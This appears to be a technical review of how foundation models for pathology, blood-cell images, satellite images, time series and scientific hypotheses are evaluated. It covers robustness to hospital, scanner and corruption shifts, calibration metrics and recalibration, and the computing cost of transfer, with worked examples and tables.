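A hospital's signature in the features causes errors only when the hospital and the diagnosis are correlated in the classifier's training data. Suppose hospital A supplies 90 tumour images and 10 healthy ones, and hospital B supplies 10 tumour images and 90 healthy ones. A classifier that only recognises the hospital is right for 180 of the 200 images, or 90 per cent. If both hospitals later send equal numbers of tumour and healthy images, its accuracy falls to 50 per cent. A random split of the original 200 images would not reveal the problem, because the test images would have the same correlation as the training images.

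De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) traced the causes of such errors in an earlier study of ten models, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. When classifiers built on the models mistook one type of cancer for another, it was often because the image resembled images of the wrong type from the same medical centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, for all but one model the centre could be predicted from the features with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy.

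*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also reports that accuracy still fell across centres after Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation, which makes the colours of images more alike, with a statistical correction of the features for differences between centres. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours in controlled staining and scanning experiments. Several foundation models remained accurate, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. A hospital may therefore be able to reduce this loss of accuracy by adding a few of its own slides to the classifier's training data.

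### Searching for the most harmful damage

PathoROB uses existing differences between hospitals. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) instead damaged images in 11 ways using REET, a toolbox for testing pathology models (*REET*, 2022). They tested 12 pathology foundation models and two ordinary image networks on four datasets, training only a simple classifier on each model's features.

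For every image and severity, REET searches for the version of the damage that raises the model's loss the most. A rotation test with a limit of 20 degrees, for example, looks for the most harmful angle within that limit. Yajnik and colleagues then average the classifier's performance over $L$ severities from mild to strong:

$$\text{PPI}=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{AUC}(\tau_l) .$$

Here $\tau_l$ is the severity on a scale from 0 to 1. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

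| Type of damage | Typical PPI |
|---|---|
| Noise, brightness and compression | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Changes in stain and colour | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| Blur, rotation, cropping and zoom | 0.8 to 1.0 |

The models did about as badly as guessing on noise, brightness and compression, and sometimes worse. Scores can fall below 0.5 because the search uses the correct answer to find the most harmful damage. Errors from real compression aren't chosen this way, so the scores are closer to a worst case than to what a hospital should expect.

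The PPI also combines clean accuracy with robustness. A model whose AUC stays at 0.85 at every severity gets a PPI of 0.85, and so does a model whose AUC falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.7. Reporting the clean AUC beside the PPI would distinguish the two models.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. The correlation between model size and PPI ranged from 0.15 to 0.55 across the datasets, and the benefit seemed to level off at 300 to 600 million parameters. In a separate test, Yajnik and colleagues grouped similar images and held out one group at a time to imitate a move to a new hospital. They report that accuracy declined slightly above 600 million parameters, but the confidence interval for the slope extends to zero, so the evidence supports a plateau better than a decline.

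This grouping reduced the average AUC by 0.02 on one dataset and by 0.23 on another, PanNuke. Part of the larger drop probably occurs because PanNuke's ordinary splits can put images of the same patient in both the training and the test data, which inflates the baseline score.

### Damaged readings and changes in the process

Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, object that corruption tests change the recorded values and not the process that generates them. Such a test can show that a model fails when readings are missing, but not how it responds when a trend steepens or a cycle lengthens, or whether it fails on particular kinds of clean series.

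They propose simulating the process. A generator with parameters $\theta$, such as the length of a cycle, produces a series $y$, and the model $M$ continues it. The evaluator then changes one parameter while keeping the others and the random noise the same, and compares a property $\delta$ of the input with the same property of the forecast:

$$\delta(y)\ \text{ and }\ \delta(M(y))\quad\text{under}\quad \text{do}(\theta_i=\alpha) .$$

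The notation $\text{do}(\theta_i=\alpha)$ means that the evaluator sets the parameter to $\alpha$, as in an experiment. Since nothing else differs between two runs, the change in the parameter must have caused any change in the forecast.

Jander and colleagues tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on six processes, with 200 steps of input, 200 steps of forecast and 50 noise sequences. Both models reproduced every cycle length from 5 to 100 steps. They did worse on a series that rises for a fixed number of steps and then falls for the same number. TimesFM-2.5 began to lose this pattern when each phase lasted 25 steps, and Chronos-2 when it lasted 50. Jander and colleagues acknowledge that the input may contain too few reversals for the models to recognise the pattern, since it covers only four phases of 50 steps or two of 100.

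Their conclusion that both models overestimate persistence is less convincing. One of the processes is

$$y_t=\beta y_{t-1}+\epsilon_t ,$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that each value depends more on the last and $\epsilon_t$ is random noise. The best forecast $h$ steps ahead is $\beta^h$ times the last value. With $\beta=0.6$, less than 1 per cent of the last value is left after ten steps, so a good forecast soon becomes a nearly flat line at zero. Both models produced such lines, and Jander and colleagues advise against using either of them for this pattern. But a forecast of the most likely path is always smoother than a noisy series, and a smooth line looks persistent to a statistic designed for noisy data.

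A similar problem affects the test of slow trends. TimesFM-2.5 underestimated a drift of up to 0.05 per step in a series whose random steps had a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of the drift from 200 steps has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{200}=0.07$, which is larger than the drift. A forecast that pulls the estimate towards zero may well be more accurate than one that uses the estimate unchanged. The evaluator knows the true parameters of a simulated process, so a fairer test would compare the model with the best forecast possible from the same input.

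Simulation is especially useful for telling a broken sensor from a real change, for example when a series has been steady at 10 and the last 20 readings are 15.

| What happened | True future | Error of a forecast of 10 | Error of a forecast of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor broke | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| The process changed | 15 | 5 | 0 |

The input is the same in both rows, so no model can be right in both unless it has other information, such as a second sensor. If a share $q$ of such jumps are real, forecasting 10 has an average error of $5q$ and forecasting 15 has an average error of $5(1-q)$. Forecasting 15 is better when more than half of the jumps are real.

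The regime fault in TS-Fault covers only the first row, so it rewards models that ignore a jump. The process with alternating phases rewards models that continue a change. An evaluator with a simulator can produce both versions from the same noise and report the two errors separately. A user who knows how often the local sensors fail can then weight the two errors accordingly.

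## Checking whether the model's confidence can be relied on

When nothing in the input distinguishes a broken sensor from a real change, a good forecast gives some probability to both. A user can then plan for either outcome, if the probabilities match how often each occurs.

Two models with the same error can differ greatly in how useful their confidence is. Suppose two classifiers each label 80 of 100 blood cells correctly. The first gives a confidence of 80 per cent for every cell. The second gives 95 per cent for 80 cells, of which it labels 76 correctly, and 20 per cent for the other 20, of which it labels 4 correctly. If a laboratory has time to check 20 cells by hand, it can check the second model's 20 low-confidence cells and end up with 96 correct labels. With the first model, it has to choose 20 cells at random and ends up with about 84.

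Both classifiers are perfectly calibrated because their confidence matches their accuracy at every level. An evaluator therefore needs to measure both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Calibration error, coverage and width

For classifiers, the usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

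$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(S_b)-\text{conf}(S_b)\bigr| ,$$

where $S_b$ is the set of predictions in bin $b$. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average. The ECE doesn't show the direction of the gap, so evaluators often also report average confidence minus average accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model.

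For forecasts with intervals from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the corresponding measures are

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{l_i\le y_i\le u_i\},\qquad \text{width}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-l_i) .$$

Suppose a shop uses 90 per cent intervals for daily demand, but actual demand falls within them on only 70 of 100 days. If the misses are split equally between the two sides, demand exceeds the upper limit on 15 days instead of 5. If the shop stocks up to this limit, it will run out three times as often as planned. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 90 per cent interval should extend 1.645 standard deviations either side of its centre, but these extend only 1.036. The shop would have to make them about 1.6 times as wide to reach 90 per cent coverage.

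Very wide intervals can cover every outcome and still be useless, so coverage means little unless the width is also known. Average coverage can also hide poor coverage under some conditions. For example, intervals that cover every weekday outcome but only 65 per cent of weekend outcomes have an overall coverage of 90 per cent.

### The three parts of the Brier score

The Brier score measures calibration and usefulness together. For events that either happen ($y_i=1$) or don't ($y_i=0$), it is the mean squared error of the probabilities. Let $n_k$ forecasts give the same probability $p_k$, let $o_k$ be the share of those events that happened, and let $\bar o$ be the share of all events that happened. Then

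$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the events, not on the model.

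In this example, three models assess 100 scientific hypotheses, half of which are true. Models B and C sort them into the same two groups of 50, the first with 45 true hypotheses and the second with 5.

| Model | Probabilities given | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

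Model A is calibrated but uninformative, since it gives the same answer whatever the hypothesis. Model C is informative but poorly calibrated.

AUROC is the same as the AUC used earlier for tissue images. Here, true hypotheses are the positive cases and ties count as half. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so B and C have the same AUROC. An evaluator can test whether a model's confidence identifies its mistakes by computing the AUROC with correct and incorrect answers in place of true and false hypotheses.

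### Are forecasting models calibrated?

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared zero-shot forecasts from five foundation models (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong) with forecasts from two baselines fitted to the target data (N-BEATS and ARIMA). The six datasets covered online reviews, shop sales, blood glucose, heart rate, crime reports and patents, and each forecast ran for 64 steps.

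Their main measure, the probabilistic calibration error (PCE), checks the nine quantiles $Q$ from 0.1 to 0.9:

$$\text{PCE}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\bigl|q-\text{share of outcomes at or below the predicted }q\text{-quantile}\bigr| .$$

The direction of the error is measured using intervals meant to contain 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of outcomes. For each interval, the actual share is subtracted from the intended share, and the differences are averaged. A positive average means the intervals are too narrow. The table gives the range across the five foundation models.

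| Dataset | PCE, foundation models | PCE, N-BEATS | PCE, ARIMA | Direction, foundation models | Direction, N-BEATS | Direction, ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.012 to 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 | −0.02 to 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.35 |
| Shop sales | 0.031 to 0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 | −0.03 to 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.26 |
| Glucose | 0.031 to 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 | −0.05 to 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
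| Heart rate | 0.048 to 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 | −0.06 to 0.11 | −0.24 | −0.41 |
| Crime | 0.014 to 0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 | −0.04 to 0.02 | −0.21 | −0.34 |
| Patents | 0.154 to 0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 | 0.03 to 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

On five datasets, every foundation model was better calibrated than both baselines. The foundation models' intervals were not consistently too wide or too narrow, while the baselines' intervals were too wide. On heart rate, for example, ARIMA's intervals should have contained 50 per cent of outcomes on average but contained 91 per cent. On patents, all the models were poorly calibrated, and their intervals were too narrow.

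ARIMA's results may reflect how Adler and colleagues computed its intervals more than the method itself. They also tested the models on pure random noise, which ARIMA can in principle describe exactly. ARIMA's central forecasts were the most accurate, but its intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been. But the foundation models' low errors don't depend on the comparison with ARIMA.

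Adler and colleagues suggest that the foundation models are well calibrated because developers train them with a quantile loss, which rewards correct probabilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because N-BEATS also worked best with a quantile loss and still produced intervals that were too wide. N-BEATS had only about 700 training steps per series, so the amount of training data may also matter.

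The glucose results are a real example of forecasts that were well calibrated but not very informative. The foundation models' quantiles were off by only 3 to 5 percentage points, but their intervals were 76 to 100 per cent as wide as intervals taken from the spread of the recorded values. On the reviews data, the intervals were only 18 to 25 per cent as wide. The glucose results also show that a good CRPS doesn't establish calibration. ARIMA had the best score on a version of the CRPS (56.3, against 56.6 for TiRex), although its PCE was more than four times TiRex's.

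Calibration got worse in forecasts of 256 steps, for which some models have to feed their own output back in. TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt normally feed back only a central forecast, which discards the uncertainty about the earlier steps. Moirai 2.0 continues from nine quantiles separately, and another method continues from 100 random samples. In tests, these last two methods produced intervals that were consistently too narrow, though less so with random samples or when the models forecast more steps at a time. TiRex and YingLong, which don't need this feedback, tended to be better calibrated. The feedback may partly explain why the TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 intervals failed at long horizons in tests by Michael and colleagues.

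### Calibration after a change of scanner

None of these results shows whether a model calibrated on one kind of data stays calibrated on another. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested this with 15 image models and four public collections of white blood cell images. They left each model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output to recognise five cell types. The training images came from the Acevedo collection, and the images in the other three came from different microscopes or scanners.

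On held-out Acevedo images, the classifiers had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.004. On the other collections it was 0.35, so confidence and accuracy differed by about 35 percentage points. Macro-F1 fell from at least 0.98 on the Acevedo images to between 0.25 and 0.70 on the other collections. The classifiers were often confidently wrong, which is especially dangerous in a laboratory that skips human review of cells classified with high confidence.

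The ranking also changed. DinoBloom-L, a model for blood cells, came first on Acevedo, but the scores there ranged only from 0.980 to 0.997, so first place meant very little. On the MLL23 collection it came tenth, with 0.552. RedDino came first on MLL23 with 0.704, although its developers designed it for red blood cells. DinoBloom-L did better with larger images but still scored below RedDino and the smaller DinoBloom-S.

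DinoBloom's developers pretrained it on all three target collections but not on Acevedo, so the study includes no target that is both new to DinoBloom and from a different scanner. Sharma and Tapadiva therefore can't separate the effect of this exposure from that of the scanner. They did fine-tune three copies of a general image model, each on a different target collection. On each target, macro-F1 rose by 0.06 to 0.13 more for the copy fine-tuned on it than for the other two copies on average. But this fine-tuning used cell labels, unlike DinoBloom's pretraining, so exposure may have had a larger or smaller effect on DinoBloom.

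### Clouds, sensor noise and small training sets

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial images. Eight had trained on such images, seven had trained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. The researchers added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities. In a separate test, they cut the classifiers' training data from 75 per cent of the available images to 1 per cent.

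On clean images, the satellite models and the photograph models had almost the same accuracy (0.847 and 0.839) and expected calibration error (ECE; 0.034 and 0.038). At the third severity level of cloud, average accuracy over all 16 models fell from 0.84 to 0.34, and ECE rose to 0.40 for the satellite models and 0.24 for the photograph models. The satellite models had the higher average ECE under every corruption at every severity.

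The table shows how well the original rankings predicted the new ones, as measured by Kendall's rank correlation. The percentages are the share of model pairs that stayed in the same order.

| Change in conditions | Accuracy ranking | ECE ranking |
|---|---|---|
| From clean images to the third level of cloud | 0.39 (70%) | 0.07 (54%) |
| From 75% to 1% of the training data | 0.75 (88%) | 0.28 (64%) |

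The ranking of models by ECE on clean images predicted their ranking on cloudy images hardly better than chance. This may be partly because some models had nearly equal ECEs on clean images, so small random differences could determine their order. Accuracy rankings are not always more stable than ECE rankings. At the third level of sensor noise, the correlation between the clean and noisy accuracy rankings was only 0.05.

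Lehmann and colleagues also let the models withhold their least confident 10 per cent of answers. This raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank towards zero as the damage increased. Some of that decline is unavoidable. When accuracy is 34 per cent, withholding 10 per cent of answers can raise it only to 38 per cent, even if every withheld answer is wrong. But the ranking of answers by confidence also got worse. A measure of its distance from a perfect ranking rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud.

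Corruption changed the satellite models' output less than the photograph models' output. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the classifiers stayed confident because the output they relied on barely reflected the corruption. The evidence is only a correlation, and one model, Panopticon, doesn't fit it, since its output was stable but it had the fewest confident errors. The two groups also differ in architecture and size, so the type of pretraining images may not be the cause of the difference between them.

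### Language models and scientific evidence

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can judge hypotheses from related experiments. A typical hypothesis is that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in one kind of cancer cell. The model reads up to 16 experimental results and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. The hypotheses cover the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. Half of the hypotheses in each area are true.

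Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses reasonably well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. Yet their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. The uncertainty term of the Brier score is also 0.25, so their miscalibration must have cancelled roughly all the benefit of their resolution. Their probabilities were mostly too low.

Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on these tasks with losses that reward accurate probabilities. The version with a classifier output reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820. To test transfer, they trained this version on two areas and tested it on the third. It kept 70.0 per cent of the fully trained model's Brier performance on drug effects but only 26.3 per cent on genetic variants. Splitting the Brier score into its components showed that calibration carried over to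 the excluded area, but the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not.

Calibration may have transferred because every area had the same share of true hypotheses, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge. Like model A in the example above, a model that learned to answer close to 0.5 when it could not tell true hypotheses from false ones would stay calibrated in a new area, even with no information about that area. A stronger test would leave out of training an area where, for example, only 10 per cent of the hypotheses are true.

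A good Brier score also doesn't guarantee that a model reacts correctly to each new result. Igoe and colleagues compared changes in the models' probabilities with the outcomes and found that all the models overreacted. The original Qwen3, answering without reasoning, changed its log-odds about eight times too much. The version with the best Brier score still changed them more than twice as much as the outcomes justified.

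Evaluators can also estimate confidence from a language model's internal state. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from this state whether an answer is correct. But the probe needs labelled answers and may learn signs of error that apply only to its training tasks. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that needs no labels. It combines the uncertainty in the model's choice of words with a measure of how closely its internal state matches words for doubt. The paper reports that this score transferred more reliably than methods trained on labelled answers across three reasoning models and four benchmarks.

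They also control for the length of the reasoning. Wrong answers often come with longer reasoning, so a confidence score could have a good AUROC merely because it reflects length. Comparing answers with reasoning of similar length shows whether the score still separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Recalibration on target data

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence without retraining the model. The simplest method is temperature scaling. A classifier first produces a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the evaluator divides all the scores by one number, $T$, before turning them into probabilities:

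$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

If two classes' scores differ by 4, the model's confidence in the higher-scoring class is 98 per cent at $T=1$ and 73 per cent at $T=4$. Changing $T$ doesn't reorder the classes, so recalibration changes none of the answers. The evaluator chooses the $T$ that gives the highest probability to the correct labels in a small calibration set.

Fitting $T$ on the source data often fails because the model is already calibrated on that data. In the blood cell study, the best source temperature was close to 1, so using it on another scanner changed little. Lehmann and colleagues found the same with clouds, where a temperature fitted on clean images left the satellite models' ECE at 0.40.

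A few labelled images from the target helped much more. Sharma and Tapadiva fitted the temperature on different numbers of these images and measured the ECE on the remaining ones.

| Data used to fit the temperature | ECE on the target |
|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.351 |
| Source images | 0.308 |
| 4 target images | 0.165 |
| 8 target images | 0.124 |
| 16 target images | 0.100 |
| 32 target images | 0.088 |
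| 64 target images | 0.081 |
| All target images | 0.074 |

Fitting the temperature on four images cut the error by more than half, and going from 32 to 64 images made little difference. A few images are enough because the temperature is the only number the method fits. But these figures are averages over 15 models and three collections, so a laboratory should check the result on its own scanner, using images not used to fit the temperature. The calibration images count towards the budget of labelled examples, as validation examples do.

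Even the best temperature left an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.004 on the source. It also can't correct probabilities that are too low across the board, as the language models' were. Platt scaling adds a second number for this:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b ,$$

where $p$ is the original probability and $p'$ the corrected one. The number $a$ makes the probabilities more or less extreme, and $b$ shifts them up or down. In the study by Igoe and colleagues, Platt scaling brought the calibration of the original models close to that of the specially trained ones. But it left their AUROC unchanged, because for any positive $a$ it keeps the hypotheses in the same order.

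When no target labels are available, a laboratory can instead adjust the image model's output to the new scanner. The usual method subtracts the average output for the new images and divides by the spread. This can do harm when one class dominates, as neutrophils do in normal blood, because the average then mostly describes that class. Sharma and Tapadiva gave each predicted cell type equal weight in the average, which lowered the ECE from 0.348 to 0.290. Also applying the source temperature lowered it to 0.254, which is still far worse than the result with four labelled images.

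*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), which examined image models on four biomedical datasets, also warns against assuming that recalibration works equally well in every domain. A method's effect on calibration can also vary within a domain. Lehmann and colleagues tried a classifier based on Gaussian processes, which represent uncertainty about the classifier itself. It roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Someone who expects both clear and cloudy images should therefore measure calibration separately for each.

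## Counting the cost of transfer

An accurate and well-calibrated model may still be a poor choice if it takes too much computing time, but published timings can conflict on whether foundation models are faster. On a smaller version of their benchmark, Shchur and colleagues report 1,518 seconds per 100 series for PatchTST, a network trained on each dataset, and 1.2 seconds for the foundation model Chronos-2. *Assessing the Operational Viability of Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Soni, Das and Guduguntla, 2026) reports about 9 milliseconds per forecast for PatchTST on an ordinary processor, and 283 milliseconds for the foundation model TimesFM-2.5 on a graphics processor (GPU).

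The two results are compatible because Soni and colleagues timed only the forecasts. At 9 milliseconds each, 100 forecasts take less than a second, so training almost certainly accounts for most of the 1,518 seconds.

### Five separate costs

| Cost | When it arises | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Once, before release | Size of the model and of its training data |
| Adaptation | For each dataset, and at each retraining | Number of datasets, labelled examples and settings tried |
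| Inference time | At every prediction | Input length, horizon and model design |
| Memory | While the model is loaded | Parameters, input length and number of series processed together |
| Generated tokens | At every answer from a language model | Length of the reasoning, right or wrong |

An organisation deciding whether to pretrain its own model has to count the cost of pretraining, but a user who downloads a released model doesn't pay it. Pretraining doesn't make forecasts slower, because the pretrained and untrained copies of a model do the same calculations. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) therefore gives one running time for both copies of each model.

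Adapting a model includes searching for good settings as well as the final training run. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) compared foundation models with random forests and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees, on 54 energy datasets. The comparison covered 250 settings for each tree method, so one search per dataset would mean 13,500 trials per method.

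### What a fair measurement holds fixed

The hardware can change which model is fastest. Pichler, Podest and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge*, timed nine forecasters on a data-centre GPU and on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Toto-2.0-22m was 7.6 times slower on the Raspberry Pi than on the GPU, and Chronos-Bolt was more than 30 times slower. The largest model, Toto-2.0-2.5B, did not fit in the Raspberry Pi's memory. Soni and colleagues report 283 milliseconds for TimesFM-2.5 and 200 for TimesFM-2.0, yet write that TimesFM-2.5 is faster. The two models ran on different GPUs, so we can't tell from these times which is faster.

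Batch size, the number of series a model processes together, matters just as much. Soni and colleagues report 3.5 forecasts per second for TimesFM-2.5, which is one divided by 0.283 seconds, so they apparently processed one series at a time, although a GPU can process many at once. For eight of the nine models that Pichler and colleagues timed with very short inputs, processing up to four times as much data in one call took at most 35 per cent longer. Speed tests should therefore use the batch size of the intended application, such as large batches for forecasting thousands of products overnight or a batch of one when someone is waiting for a single sensor's forecast.

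Evaluators also need to hold the input length and the horizon constant. In *TS-Memory* (2026), Chronos-Bolt's running time on one dataset rose from 14.5 to 97.7 seconds when the horizon grew from 96 to 720 steps. Equal inputs aren't always possible. Wen and colleagues gave most models 8,192 input steps but Sundial only 2,880 because of limits in its design, so Sundial's running time needs a separate label.

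Some forecasting models produce intervals by sampling many possible futures. Pichler and colleagues timed a single sample from Toto-1.0, which understates the wait for a user who needs a hundred. Numerical precision also affects speed and memory, so *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) uses the same 32-bit precision for every model.

The time and memory needed for loading matter if the program restarts for every request, but hardly matter for a service that runs all day. *Towards Reliable Zero-Shot Crowd Forecasting* (2026) reports memory use separately for loading, the first forecast and later forecasts. Its results show that a model's file size is not enough to plan memory. TimesFM needed up to 887 MB while loading, roughly the size of its file. Chronos-2 has a file about half that size, but it took up much more additional memory during its first forecast.

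### The accuracy-cost frontier

A model is on the accuracy-cost frontier if no other model in the comparison is at least as good on both accuracy and cost and better on one of them. The figures below come from Shchur and colleagues, whose skill score measures improvement over the seasonal naive rule.

| Model | Skill score (%) | Seconds per 100 series | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 43.4 | 0.4 | Yes |
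| Chronos-2 | 51.1 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Moirai-2.0 | 41.7 | 0.4 | Only if rounding hides a lead in speed |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 44.0 | 5.2 | No |
| TabPFN-TS | 47.6 | 270.3 | No |
| PatchTST | 35.0 | 1,517.7 | No |

TiRex and Chronos-2 are both on the frontier because one is faster and the other more accurate. TimesFM-2.5 is not on it because Chronos-2 is more accurate and takes less than a quarter of the time. Being on the frontier is not enough reason to recommend a model, since the seasonal naive rule would also qualify with a skill score of zero because it takes almost no time to run.

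A user should normally replace a model that lies off the frontier with one that beats it on both measures. But the user may have good reasons to keep it, such as better results on their own kind of data or a practical burden that the chart leaves out. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a model for tables that ranks sixth on the full benchmark without any training on time series. A company that already uses it for tables might prefer to use it for time series too, rather than maintain a second model.

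Parameter count is a poor substitute for measured resource use, and it doesn't reliably predict accuracy either. According to *Timestral* (2026), a forecaster with 28 million parameters beat Toto-2.0-2.5B, which is about 90 times larger, on all six measures over three benchmarks. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* reports that five versions of a new model make up the entire accuracy frontier, whether models are compared by parameter count or running time. Both claims come from the models' own developers.

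A combination of models can also be on the frontier. Soni and colleagues propose sending a share $\alpha$ of the series to a foundation model and the rest to small trained models, at an average cost of

$$C=\alpha C_{\text{foundation}}+(1-\alpha)C_{\text{small}} .$$

They set the foundation model's cost at 1,000 times the small model's. With $\alpha=0.3$, the combination costs 301 units and has a MASE of 0.970. The foundation model alone costs 1,000 units and scores 0.989, so the combination has both lower cost and lower error. Small models alone score 1.178 but cost only 1 unit, so they stay on the frontier.

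Soni and colleagues used the same 5,089 series to choose their rules for dividing the series and to measure the gain, which probably makes the gain look larger than it is. The factor of 1,000 also calls for caution because it comes from their timings on different hardware, apparently with one series run at a time.

### When a small trained model becomes cheaper

PatchTST's position in the table depends on how many forecasts share the cost of its training. Suppose training and tuning a small model costs $F$ = €20 per dataset, each of its predictions costs $c_s$ = €0.00001, and each zero-shot prediction from a foundation model costs $c_f$ = €0.00021. These numbers are invented. For $N$ predictions on one dataset, the two options cost the same when

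$$F+c_sN=c_fN,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N^*=\frac{F}{c_f-c_s}=\frac{20}{0.0002}=100{,}000 .$$

Above 100,000 predictions, the small model is cheaper. With $D$ datasets, the user has to train it $D$ times, so it is cheaper only when the total number of predictions exceeds $D\times N^*$. The table divides five million predictions equally among different numbers of datasets.

| Datasets | Predictions per dataset | Small models | Foundation model |
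|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000,000 | €70 | €1,050 |
| 10 | 500,000 | €250 | €1,050 |
| 50 | 100,000 | €1,050 | €1,050 |
| 500 | 10,000 | €10,050 | €1,050 |

A foundation model may also have a one-off cost $S$, such as setting up a GPU server, which all the datasets share. The break-even point per dataset is then

$$N^*(D)=\frac{F-S/D}{c_f-c_s} .$$

If $S$ is €400 and there are fewer than 20 datasets, the small models are cheaper at any number of predictions. The break-even point is 50,000 predictions per dataset with 40 datasets and 95,000 with 400. An organisation that pretrains its own model should include the cost of pretraining in $S$.

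If the small model needs full retraining every month, its break-even point rises to 1.2 million predictions a year on each dataset. Here $D$ counts trained models, not individual series. Soni and colleagues give the example of a retailer that would have to maintain 100,000 XGBoost models for 100,000 products. But their own XGBoost model takes the identity of the series as an input, so one model can learn from many series.

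The calculation also assumes that the two models are equally accurate. If the foundation model's better forecasts save the user more than €0.0002 each, the small model never becomes cheaper overall. For many businesses, even a small difference in accuracy will matter more than computing costs.

### Do small dedicated models still win?

In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuned foundation models don't consistently improve on small dedicated ones by enough to justify their larger size. Their data cover two years of daily electricity use in one home. Each model receives 128 days and forecasts the next 128.

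| Model | Parameters | Use | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.0 | 500 million | Zero-shot | 4.63 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | 500 million | Fine-tuned | 4.49 |
| SAMFormer | 49,500 | Trained from scratch | 4.28 |
| TiRex | 35 million | Zero-shot | 3.78 |

SAMFormer has about one ten-thousandth as many parameters as the fine-tuned TimesFM, and its error is 5 per cent lower. However, zero-shot TiRex has the lowest error, 12 per cent below SAMFormer's, if the zero-shot and fine-tuning tests used the same days, which the paper doesn't specify. SAMFormer's result is therefore better evidence against TimesFM-2.0 on this dataset than against foundation models in general. It is also weak evidence, because two years of daily data contain only two complete, non-overlapping stretches of 256 days.

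Karaouli and colleagues mention the models' memory use but didn't measure it. At four bytes per parameter, TimesFM-2.0's parameters would take up about 2 GB and SAMFormer's about 0.2 MB. The newer forecasters that Pichler and colleagues measured are mostly smaller than TimesFM-2.0.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Memory for parameters (GB) | Cost of an update as the history grows |
|---|---|---|---|
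| Toto-2.0-22m | 22 | 0.10 | Grows in proportion |
| Chronos-2-small | 28 | 0.10 | Recalculates the whole history |
| TiRex-2 | 82.5 | 0.32 | Constant |
| Chronos-2 | 120 | 0.45 | Recalculates the whole history |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 200 | 0.86 | Grows in proportion |

TiRex-2 keeps a fixed-size summary, so it updates a forecast in 14 milliseconds on the GPU and about 120 on the Raspberry Pi, even after a million steps. Toto and TimesFM store intermediate results for every past step, and with 64 series at once, these filled the GPU's 48 GB of memory before a million steps. Cutting the history to 2,048 steps avoids the problem and makes Toto-2.0-22m the fastest model on most of the small devices. Pichler and Podest also helped develop TiRex-2, so an independent replication would be useful.

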